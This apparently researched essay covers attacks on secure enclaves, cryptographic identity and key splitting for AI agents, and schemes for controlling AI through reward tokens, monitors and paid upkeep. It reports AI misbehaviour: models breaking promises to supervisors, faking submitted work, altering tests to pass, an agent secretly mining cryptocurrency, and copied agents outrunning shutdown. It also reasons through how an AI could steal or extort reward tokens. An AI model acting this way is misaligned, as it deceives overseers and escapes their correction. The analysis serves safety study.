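Schneier, a security expert, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Enclaves appeal to cloud customers largely because they hide data from the cloud company, whose staff have physical access to the servers.

Intel's reply is fair to anyone who read its 2021 paper, and a customer who mainly worries about remote hackers loses little. But many blockchain projects let anyone join with a server at home, as long as it presents a valid attestation. Chuang and colleagues criticise this mismatch between what the manufacturers promise and how people use their chips. TEE_HEE had the same problem, since its developers relied on an Intel chip to keep them out of a machine they had physical access to, which Intel had never promised the chip would do.

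### Repairing the encryption

One remedy is to add a new random number or counter value to the encryption at every write, so that equal data no longer produces equal ciphertext. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers did this, but they encrypted at most 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted its server enclaves to handle a terabyte. The processor would have to store an extra number for every small block of memory, which would take up space and slow the processor down. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware.

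Programmers can protect a few important secrets themselves. The TEE.fail researchers, quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's article, suggest adding a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data before encryption. This would double the memory the protected data takes up, which is practical for a private key but not for the weights of a large model.

Integrity checks are another remedy. The processor stores a short check value with each block of memory and rejects any block that doesn't match its value. Intel offers such a mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. It does nothing against WireTap or TEE.fail, in which the interposer only reads memory traffic without changing it.

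The checks are also incomplete if old data can still pass them. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that makes a memory module discard selected writes. The previous data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor uses it without detecting that it is old. The parts cost $159, not counting labour. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe it as the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

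On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues switched another user's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form, and restored the original data so that the victim noticed nothing. They also started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a quote containing the false measurement, even with Intel's stronger integrity checks. TEE_HEE's followers would compare the launch measurement with the published code, and an attacker can falsify it this way without stealing a key.

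The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP. Both companies again said the attack was outside their threat models, and no simple software patch is possible, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. To stop all these attacks, a processor would need encryption that changes with every write, integrity checks, and a way to recognise old data.

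AMD has begun to add physical protection to some other chips. Its new Versal TR devices have a second layer of silicon with sensors, bonded to the back of the main chip. This layer prevents the chip from starting if someone tampers with or removes it. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that samples will not be available until the second half of 2027. The devices are for uses such as defence systems and networking equipment, and are not server processors. The sensors cover the chip but not the wires to its memory, so they would probably not detect an interposer.

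### Proving who guards the machine

If a processor cannot resist someone who opens the server, its users can insist on a server that strangers cannot physically reach. An ordinary attestation doesn't show where a server is. Flashbots points out that an operator could run one in a basement and still produce a valid attestation. Timing a signal, as proposed for tracking exported AI chips, is too imprecise to distinguish a data centre from a basement across the street.

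Most of the proposals instead use the processor's identification number. A trusted organisation lists the numbers of the machines it guards, and a user checks that the number in a quote is on the list. Quotes forged on an unguarded machine fail this check because they carry that machine's number. Google now runs a public registry of its machines, and Flashbots has added the registry to its checks.

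*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's version, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) instead ties the enclave to a TPM, a separate security chip for which the cloud company has issued a certificate. Sakurai compares these and other schemes, and proposes one called TEE Anchor.

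| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for cloud companies registered with it | AMD processors only, and apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| Rezabek and colleagues | The cloud company, through a TPM | Takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, and TPMs have flaws of their own |
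| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Registration needs costly steps such as a visit by witnesses |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation the user trusts | Depends entirely on that organisation's guards |

In Sakurai's tests, TEE Anchor added only about 5 milliseconds to a check. It supports Intel and AMD processors and is also designed for Arm's new server enclaves, though Sakurai could test those only in emulation.

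These lists would solve TEE_HEE's original problem fairly well. Its developers could rent a server from Google and publish a quote with a number from Google's registry. They could not then install an interposer, and followers would have to trust Google's guards instead of the developers' promises. That seems good enough for a chatbot, but it is less reassuring for an agent whose wallet holds more than a technician earns in a year. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways to get an interposer into a guarded data centre, and an attacker needs only one brief visit. The lists also exclude volunteers who run a server at home, whom many blockchain projects wanted to include.

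Users also need to know that they are connected to the machine they checked. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can silently redirect a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this kind of attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The affected systems include one that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages. Sakurai argues that checking the machine's number would limit the damage, because an attacker could then redirect the user only to another guarded machine.

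### Attacks that need no physical access

Guards cannot stop a software-only attack, and researchers published several such attacks against AMD's enclaves in 2026. In January, a team at the CISPA research centre in Germany disclosed StackWarp, which lets whoever controls a server run their own code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had already released updates for most of the affected processors, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

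Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April, goes further. It misconfigures the connections inside the processor during start-up, so that the table controlling access to protected memory is never set up properly. The attacker can then read and change that memory and forge attestations. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD released firmware updates for this attack too. Both manufacturers treat software attacks as their responsibility, but not attacks that use interposers.

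An update may not be enough if an attacker has already extracted the processor's root secret. In May, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted this secret using only software on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. AMD derives a new attestation key from the secret for each firmware version, so that a key stolen from old firmware cannot sign for newer firmware. Someone who has the secret can compute the key for any version, including unreleased ones. A user who receives a quote from such a processor cannot tell whether its owner installed the update or forged a quote that lists it.

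## Agents whose identity and money sit on a public ledger

An enclave like TEE_HEE's protects a wallet by making its private key hard to copy. If someone copies the key anyway, the ledger doesn't protect the owner, but it still prevents the people holding copies from spending more than the wallet contains.

### One hundred coins and four keys

A digital coin is only data, so its owner could try to send the same coin to two people. A signature proves that the owner approved a payment but doesn't prevent this double-spending, as Nakamoto pointed out in *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that introduced the currency. A bank prevents double-spending by keeping the accounts itself. Nakamoto replaced the bank with a network of computers that agree on one order for all payments. They record payments in blocks, each containing a hash of the block before it, and creating a block takes a lot of computation.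 Anyone altering an old payment would have to redo that computation for its block and every later one. Many newer ledgers choose blocks by voting instead, but they also produce a single accepted history.

A public ledger prevents the same coins from being spent twice, but it doesn't prevent thieves from copying the key that controls them. Suppose an agent's wallet holds 100 coins and three thieves each get a copy of its key. The agent and the thieves each sign a payment of all 100 coins to a separate wallet of their own. All four signatures are valid, but the ledger accepts only one payment because the original wallet is then empty. If the first payment is for only 60 coins, the other parties can compete for the remaining 40.

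If a thief copies an agent's key, both the thief and the owner can spend the agent's money, and whichever payment is recorded first on the ledger takes effect. On many ledgers, the thief can offer a higher fee to get ahead of a payment the owner signed earlier. The copied key still works after the wallet is emptied, so the thief can also take money that arrives later. An owner who rescues the coins therefore also has to give a new address to everyone who pays the agent.

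The companies that issue certain coins, including USDC, can freeze them remotely, but no company can freeze bitcoin or ether, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded*. If a robot pays for its charging in USDC and a thief takes the coins, the owner could ask Circle, which issues USDC, to freeze them. But Circle could also freeze the robot's money when the owner has done nothing wrong.

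All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature, since a forger would have the same power over a wallet as someone who copied its key. In early December 2026, US intelligence officials and large technology companies urged everyone to upgrade their digital defences after AI-assisted discoveries in cryptography. The officials saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to Shukla and Lee in *Crypto's crisis of faith deepens as AI threatens to crack Bitcoin's code*.

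### A neural network computed from its key

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Keisuke Suzuki of Hokkaido University uses a ledger to give an agent a single history as well as a wallet. The agent is a tiny neural network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 16 internal values that carry over from one step to the next. A standard function expands the agent's 32-byte private key into 1,664 random-looking bytes, which become the network's 416 weights. Suzuki never trains the network, so it has no useful skill.

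To register the agent, its host (the computer that runs it) publishes the agent's public key and a hash of its weights, called a commitment. The host also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that both came from the same private key. For every later step, it sends the ledger a signature made with the agent's key and a new proof that:

1. the weights match the commitment on the ledger;
2. the network started from the state it had reached at the last recorded step;
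3. running the network with those weights produces the new state.

A program on the ledger rejects the step if any part of this fails. The host doesn't have to prove again that the weights came from the key, because it did so at registration and the commitment hasn't changed since. The weights and the internal values stay on the host, and the ledger receives only their hashes.

Suzuki ran the agent on a test version of the Solana ledger, where the coins have no value. It completed 166 steps in 2.36 days, about one every 20 minutes, and the ledger rejected none of them. The host program restarted twice, once after a network failure, and each time resumed from the last recorded state. Each proof took about 39 seconds on a graphics card, which is far too slow to prove every movement of a walking robot, and a larger network would take longer.

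Separate tests checked whether the program would reject invalid steps.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Sending the proof of an old step again | Rejected |
| Signing with another key, signing the wrong message or leaving out the signature | Rejected |
| Running a step with different weights | Rejected |
| Sending two versions of the same step at once | One accepted, one rejected |

Suzuki wrote these attacks and held the keys, so the tests show that the program makes the intended checks, but not whether an outsider could find a way around them.

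The signature alone would keep out a stranger, even one with a perfect copy of the weights. The check on the weights guards against the agent's own operator, who has the key and could otherwise replace the network while keeping its name and history. This would matter to a customer who had come to trust the agent. Suzuki acknowledges an easier method for a network this small, which is for the operator to publish the weights and let anyone rerun each step.

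### Two agents with the same key

Suzuki also tested whether different keys produce agents that behave differently. Two agents, alice and bob, received the same inputs for 20 steps. Suzuki measured the distance between their internal values as the square root of the sum of the 16 squared differences. This distance averaged 0.68, well above the 0.1 that Suzuki had set beforehand as the smallest difference that would count. In a simulation of 500 other pairs with different keys, every pair also exceeded 0.1.

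As a control, two hosts ran the agent with the same key, and the distance between the two copies was exactly zero at every step. This confirmed that the calculation is repeatable, but it also means that anyone with the key can copy the agent exactly. Bringing a new copy up to date also requires the inputs the original has received, because the ledger stores only a hash of the agent's current state. In this experiment, the inputs followed a fixed formula.

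Computing the weights from the key makes the agent easier to steal, because a thief has to take only 32 bytes instead of 1,664. But it also gives some protection against forgery, because someone who could forge the agent's signatures but did not have the original 32 bytes could not compute its weights and so could not record a step.

If the original and a copy both submit step 167, the ledger accepts whichever submission arrives first. The agent that loses keeps running and can compete to record step 168 if it knows the accepted state. Somebody with the key could also register the agent with another program or on another ledger, where it would build up a separate history. Anyone could see that the two agents share a public key, but the protocol has no rule for deciding which history is real.

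Suzuki acknowledges that the host can halt the agent by sending no more steps, or seize it by copying the key, which sits unencrypted on that one computer. After a leak, an ordinary wallet's owner can move the coins to a new key, but this agent cannot move its identity. The thief could also compute any replacement key derived from the old one, so the owner would have to abandon the identity and start again. The agent could have registered a separate recovery key at the start, but the design doesn't include one. No one can add one to the existing programs, because Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change them on August 2, 2026. That decision also protects the agent from anyone who wants to rewrite its rules.

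### Identity for a robot that keeps learning

Suzuki's agent cannot learn by ordinary training, because the new weights would no longer match its key. A household robot that learns on the job changes its weights, so a hash of them is out of date after the first update. A hash is also of little use for robots that don't learn. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hash cannot tell agents from one release apart, because they all have the same one. The paper's framework also gives each agent its own private key, which someone who copies only the model doesn't get. But a thief who copies a robot's entire storage may well get both.

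A learning robot could instead have an identity based on what its operator allows it to do. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing this down in a contract that sets out the robot's purpose, its powers, what it must never do, which bodies it may use and who may update it. A hash of the contract serves as the robot's identity. The robot can learn freely within the contract. Giving it wider powers, moving it to a new body or switching to another company's model requires the operator's signature and produces a new hash. These changes go into a public log that people can add to but not rewrite, so the scheme doesn't need a cryptocurrency ledger.

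For example, a robot might learn to grip objects lower down because a glass shelf bends, which stays within the contract. If it generalised this into a rule to ignore its grip limits whenever it was unsure, it would be giving itself new powers, and the operator would have to approve the rule.

A monitor outside the model enforces the contract by checking what each proposed action would affect. Qin and colleagues tested several kinds of monitor against 32 disguised attacks, in software, not on a robot. A monitor that checked only the names of actions let through 75% of the attacks, while one that traced the actions' effects let through none. They acknowledge that the protection depends on the monitor judging effects correctly, which nobody knows how to guarantee for a machine that can take any action.

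They also tested whether an operator could detect a swapped model from its behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from different companies, gave identical answers to all 24 questions about following the operator's rules. A supplier could have replaced one with the other without changing the result. A longer test might have distinguished the two models, but any fixed set of questions can miss a difference it doesn't cover.

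Under this scheme, a copy of the robot's files in a second body is unauthorised until the operator signs for that body. This could help an insurer work out which robot had permission to be in a customer's kitchen, but it wouldn't stop a thief from running the copied weights without the monitor. The operator's key becomes the most valuable thing to steal, since whoever has it can sign any contract. Qin and colleagues add that an operator who has to sign too often may stop reading the requests.

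### Copies that share one allowance

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit copied agents without a ledger. A central organisation called the Provider keeps a register of agents, and only people who have proved they are human can add to it. An agent that copies itself to another computer therefore cannot register the copy. The copy can still use its parent's name and keys, but it gets only its parent's permissions.

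The limits work because somebody outside the agent keeps count. Before one agent can contact another, it has to get a one-time key from the Provider, which allows a set number of keys for each pair of agents. The agent uses the key to obtain a token from the agent it wants to contact. The token expires after a certain time or number of requests. In one of the paper's examples, a calendar agent may have 15 one-time keys. If each token allows 10 requests, the agent can send:

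15 keys × 10 requests = 150 requests

If the agent makes three copies of itself and gives them its keys and tokens, the four still share 150 requests, just as four holders of the same wallet key share only 100 coins. Here, though, everyone has to trust the Provider to count honestly and stay online. Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider follows the rules but might try to learn who contacts whom.

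The system cannot tell the parent from its copies, so a user who deactivates the agent cuts off all of them. This is useful in an emergency, but the user then has to register the original again with new keys. The cutoff may also be delayed, because agents don't check with the Provider on each request. An agent that hasn't been notified of the deactivation might accept an existing token until it expires.

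Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks. The system blocked seven, including an attempt by an agent to register copies of itself. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token and could use it until the token reached its limit. The checks added about 0.17 seconds to tasks that took between half a minute and six minutes. The limits apply only where other agents require a token, so a copy can still read the files on its own computer or use a website that doesn't work with the Provider.

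### Splitting a key between machines

One break-in is enough to steal Suzuki's agent, because a single computer holds its key. An owner can instead split a key so that, for example, any two of three machines can use it together. Take a key with the value 7. The owner chooses a line that has this value at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x, and gives each machine one point on the line as its share:

machine 1: 7 + 3 × 1 = 10

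machine 2: 7 + 3 × 2 = 13

machine 3: 7 + 3 × 3 = 16

A thief who steals one share cannot work out the key, because lines through that point can have any value at x = 0. Two shares determine the line, and the first two give the key as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about the key. To require three shares, they use a curve instead of a line.

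If the machines put the key back together for every payment, a thief could steal it then. Threshold signing avoids this. Suppose signing a payment involves multiplying the key by 5. Machine 1 multiplies its share and gets 50, and machine 2 gets 65. Combining these as before gives 2 × 50 − 65 = 35, which is 5 × 7, although neither machine ever had the 7. Real signatures need more steps, but many use the same principle. The result looks like any other signature, so the ledger needs no changes. The machines can also create the key jointly, so nobody ever has all of it.

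Requiring more shares from the same number of machines makes theft harder but permanent loss more likely, as with chip licences that need several signatures. Suppose each machine has a 5% chance per year of a break-in and a 5% chance of permanently losing its share, and that these events are independent.

| Shares needed | Stolen shares that let a thief spend | Lost shares that lock the wallet forever | Chance of theft per year | Chance of permanent loss per year |
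|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit key | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring every share almost eliminates theft but makes permanent loss likely. If one share were lost, the coins would still be visible on the ledger, but nobody could move them.

In practice the risks are rarely independent. Three machines with the same software can have the same bug, and one administrator may have the passwords to all of them. Two operators who collude in a two-of-three arrangement can reconstruct the key in secret, and the ledger will show no sign of it until they spend the money. To limit thefts of shares over a longer period, the machines can regularly replace their shares with points on a new line that still has the value 7 at x = 0. A thief who steals one share in January and another in June then can't combine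 them to recover the key.

### The theft from Binance

When a key is split into shares held by several machines, an attacker who can make those machines sign doesn't need to steal any of the shares. On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within about 20 minutes. The Geek's *Как хакеры украли $6,3 млрд в криптовалюте* reports that Binance had split the key to the wallet it used for everyday payments. The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026) reports that the exchange has not identified any leak of a private key. Investigators believe the hackers reached the internal system that authorises payments.

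The hackers had got in through employees, one of whom received malicious software as a test task from a fake employer. They then used one of Binance's own AI tools to extend their access, The Geek reports. On the Ethereum ledger, they made a Binance wallet authorise a program of about 130 lines that sent the wallet's money to them. They also kept taking new deposits, according to an analysis cited by The Block. The split key slowed the defence because Binance had no single key that could revoke the authorisation at once.

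The hackers also hurried to buy ether with coins that an issuer could freeze, accepting losses of up to 26%. Binance later said that about $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted.

The machines that hold the shares would have to check each payment against the owner's rules themselves, as the separate signing module in *AESP* does. For the agent with 100 coins, each machine could refuse to sign for more than 10 coins a day. Someone who tricked the agent could then take only 10 of the 100 coins before the owner noticed the next morning. A strict limit would also block large payments the agent had good reason to make, so the owner would need a way to approve exceptions.

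### Who could stop an agent with a split key

Suzuki suggests splitting the agent's key among several hosts but has not built this. No single host could then sign as the agent, though the hosts would have to produce its proofs jointly without any of them seeing the whole key. If one host kept readable weights to run the network, it could still copy the network, but the copy could not record a step on the ledger.

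Splitting the key would also keep a host from halting the agent, as long as enough other hosts kept running it. Suzuki warns that if such an agent could also earn its own upkeep and create child agents, no single operator could stop it. Suzuki therefore holds that a group must be able to vote to pause the agent before it is given those abilities.

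## Paying an AI in tokens it cannot forge

Enclaves and split keys restrain an AI whatever its goals are. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a scheme that would instead give an AI a reason to cooperate, and credited it to the researcher Carl Shulman. Designers would build the AI to value certain secret numbers for their own sake, and humans would release them gradually in return for good conduct.

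Before switching the AI on, the designers would generate a large set of random numbers, called cryptographic reward tokens, and use each one to lock a message. They would build the locked messages into the AI's goal, which would be to open as many as possible, and keep the tokens in a guarded store. The AI could check a token by trying it on a message, but it could not work out the token from the message.

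This design avoids a weakness of simpler rewards. An AI that wants a high score may be able to edit the memory where its score is kept, which researchers call wireheading. An AI that wants tokens could also edit its memory to make itself believe it had received some, but it would have no reason to, because the belief wouldn't let it open any messages.

A token is information, so anyone who has it can copy it. This hardly matters while there is only one AI, because each token opens only one message. But if the AI copies itself, a single released token could satisfy every copy. If the AI were paid with a coin on a ledger instead, its copies would have to share that coin.

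### Four premises

The scheme works only if all of these are true:

1. The AI has the goal of collecting tokens, and no stronger goal.
2. Nobody can forge or guess a token.
3. The store is safe.
4. The AI expects to get more from obeying than from stealing.

The second premise is the easiest to satisfy, since nobody can guess a long random number. Bostrom warns that a very capable AI might still recover the numbers from physical traces in the device that generated them. If a program generated the numbers from a seed, the AI might guess the seed. The inner encryption of the Unitree G1's settings files has the same weakness.

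The humans also have to recognise good conduct, or they will pay the AI for deceiving them. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on a test of freelance work, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model. Reviewers could detect the cheating only by opening the 3D model and checking its shape, so under a token scheme a less careful reviewer would have paid for the faked work.

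### When stealing is the better bet

Suppose an AI can earn 1,000 tokens by obeying, the store holds a million, and a failed theft forfeits everything. If the AI values every token equally and its chance of stealing the whole store is p, obeying pays only while:

1,000 > p × 1,000,000

p < 0.1%

A store that stops 99.8% of thefts would therefore not be secure enough, because a 0.2% chance at a million tokens is worth 2,000. The AI also has to trust the humans to pay. If it expects to receive only half of what it earns, obeying is worth 500 tokens and the limit falls to 0.05%. The AI acts on its own estimate of these chances, so an overconfident AI might attack a store it had almost no chance of opening.

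The humans could divide the tokens among separate stores. If one theft could reach only 10,000 tokens, the AI would do better by obeying as long as the theft had less than a 10% chance of success. The humans can't keep a small store and make more tokens later, because each token has to match a message that was in the AI's goal from the start.

Bostrom suggests shaping the AI's values so that the size of the store hardly matters. The first token would provide 99% of all the value the AI could ever get, the second 99% of what remained, and so on. Suppose obeying gives the AI at least a 99% chance of receiving the next token, while disobeying carries at least a 2% risk of losing it. Counting the greatest possible value as 1, the AI compares:

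obeying: at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801

stealing: at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

Obeying is slightly better for the AI than stealing, even if a successful theft would yield every token in the store. Theft is now worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 98%, up from 0.1%. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, explains that if an AI heavily discounts later rewards, long-term plans are also not worth a short-term risk of detection.

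But after three tokens, only a millionth of the original value remains. If the AI had another goal, even a weak one, that goal could by then matter more to it than all the remaining tokens. The calculation therefore relies heavily on the first premise.

Critics can object that no store is safe from an AI much more capable than its guards. One reply is that the store only has to be secure enough to make theft a bad bet, much as the US standard for cryptographic modules aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. This is a good reply if the AI's chance of success is low, but the tokens don't lower that chance. The essay *option control* discusses such schemes as "rewarding cooperation" and argues that they probably need some success with other safeguards too, because otherwise the AI could get the reward more easily in another way.

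The AI could get tokens it hasn't earned by deceiving, bribing or threatening the people who release them. Those people could split the store's key among themselves, as the owner of a wallet can, so that no one person could open it. The AI could still target several of them, and a token handed over under threat opens a message just as well as an earned one.

Bostrom proposes that the humans be able to destroy the tokens quickly if the AI tries to seize them. This is a strong threat, but the humans can carry it out in full only once. After that, the AI has no tokens left to lose, so the humans would also need a reliable way to switch it off.

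### Whoever has the tokens controls the AI

The AI works for anyone who pays it. If a job normally earns 1,000 tokens, a thief who copies 1% of the million in the store could buy ten jobs of any kind. The thief might be an employee, a foreign government or another AI. Anyone who steals the store gains the same control over a powerful AI that its honest operators had, and a tempting store would attract many more attackers than the AI alone.

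Copying leaves the original tokens in place, so the operators might not notice the theft until the AI began working for someone else. They could respond by giving the AI all the stolen tokens at once, which would leave the thief with nothing to offer. But this would reward the AI for a leak, and it might then try to cause another.

### Whether training can install the goal

Programmers can write a spending limit into a payment module, but nobody knows how to write a goal into a modern AI model. Developers instead train the model on examples and reward the behaviour they like. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the job well or to get high scores, and the two look identical whenever the grader rewards good work.

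In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, so that the model could not simply imitate what it had read.

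Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they needed it to finish a programming task. The table shows how often they broke the promise. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 that came from early and late in one training run and had no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
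|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had learned anything from the documents. It became mostly honest only when it believed honesty would earn a good score. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result. Across 14 programming tests, the late version also sided with the grader more than the early version did on harmless questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

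Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks, which the models learned to pass by altering the tests. On short programming problems, beliefs about the grader shifted the style of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

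These results make the first premise somewhat more plausible, since ordinary training can apparently give a model an unintended desire to please its grader. But a grader's approval offers much weaker protection than a token, which is a secret number nobody can forge, because a model can often win approval with work that only looks correct.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leaders. Their measurements identified the intended favourite of the grader and leadership versions in all four tests. The user version leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four. The researchers attribute this to the training rather than the measurement, and they suspect that such brief training creates surface habits rather than deep preferences. It would be dangerous to rely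 mainly on an AI's desire for tokens as a safeguard if that desire were only a surface habit.

A model might also seek approval only to achieve something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish this from a desire for approval itself, because both produce the same behaviour under supervision. An AI that collected tokens only to avoid retraining would lose interest in them once nobody could retrain it. Even an AI that wanted reward for its own sake might, in the extreme case, try to seize the process that grants it.

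Developers could adapt the same experiment to test whether an AI has the goal of getting tokens, by convincing one copy that an action earns tokens and another that it forfeits them, then comparing what the copies do. But Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which might notice that someone had planted the belief. Their evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

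### Making an agent pay for its upkeep

Under control by upkeep, an agent has to pay for its own computing. It stops when its funds run out, because the computer's owner can switch the machine off whatever the agent's goals are. Unlike the token scheme, this doesn't require anyone to install a goal in the agent.

*A path to AI* (Dronic, 2017) combined the two ideas. Its tokens are keys to encrypted data about people, which an AI would need to keep its picture of the world up to date. The AI could rent the keys with money it had earned, steal them from people's wallets or try to break the encryption. If it attacked the encryption, the people running the ledger would revert the ledger to an earlier record and continue with an older, safe version of the AI. This might deprive the attacking AI of new data, but it would not erase the data the AI had already decrypted or stop it from running on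 another computer if somebody was willing to host it.

In *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, Carlson (2019) proposed denying society's resources to an AI that misbehaves. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a ledger, would enforce the rules faster than people could, and operators could shut down faulty components remotely or automatically. But a program on a ledger can only record a decision or withhold a payment. For it to shut down a computer, someone has to connect it to the power switch, and an owner who profits from the AI may not want to do that.

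### When an agent can pay for itself and its copies

Qu and colleagues describe two conditions that would let an agent escape control by upkeep. The first is breaking even. Over a day, a week or some other period, its expected revenue has to cover its costs:

expected revenue ≥ running the model + outside tools + computers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

An agent that breaks even can still lose its only computer, however much money it has. The second condition is that it creates working copies faster than other people shut them down:

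new copies per day > shutdowns per day

Suppose each copy earns $30 a day and costs $24 a day to run, leaving $6. If setting up another copy costs $60, each copy can pay for a new one every 10 days, a rate of 0.1 a day. If copies survive for 20 days on average, the shutdown rate is 0.05 a day. Ten copies would then become about 45 in a month.

If the running cost rises to $28, each copy saves only $2 a day and needs 30 days to pay for another. The rate of new copies falls to 0.033 a day, below the shutdown rate, and ten copies would shrink to about six in a month. A 17% increase in running costs can therefore turn a population's growth into decline while every copy still makes a profit.

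Qu and colleagues use the two conditions to define four levels of independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools at a sponsor's expense | Close the sponsor's accounts or end the program |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | Shut down its computer |
| 3 | Pay for copies on other computers | Shut down copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Also change its own methods and code | The same, but it adapts to countermeasures |

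### How much agents can earn

When Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026, agents seemed far from supporting themselves. Their main evidence was the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept each result. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

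新智元 reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of the same name at its high effort setting, more than 16 times the best result from 13 months earlier. No other model in Anthropic's comparison scored above 21.3%.

A high score doesn't guarantee a profit. The 240 projects were worth a little over $144,000, or about $600 each. If clients paid only for acceptable work, and the projects an agent completed were worth as much as the ones it failed, the July results would imply these earnings:

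| Model | Success rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $97 | $150 |

An agent that spent its full allowance on every project would have lost money or barely broken even. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the expected revenue is about $248, so an agent could spend $150 on each attempt and have $98 left. This estimate leaves out the cost of finding clients, who might also stop hiring an agent that failed them more than half the time.

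There is also evidence that the strongest models are still unreliable workers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. But Qu and colleagues point out that an agent only has to be profitable in some narrow field, or some of the time, to pay for a server.

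They cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a week of continuous work. These figures come from different systems and leave out some costs, so they don't show that anyone has built a self-supporting agent. But they suggest that an agent might support itself with cheap, mediocre work, and the rise in the index since April makes the break-even condition a weak safeguard.

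### Money that nobody can freeze

A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, but most cryptocurrency ledgers have no central authority to do this. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue that this creates new kinds of harm when the account holder is an AI agent. Investigators may be unable to stop the agent's payments, identify it from its wallet address or recover what it has taken.

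Mistakes are also hard to undo. Marino and Juels describe an agent, Lobstar Wilde, that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An agent may also get money that nobody meant it to have. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba discovered that one of their agents, without being told to, had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency (earn coins by doing computations for a ledger).

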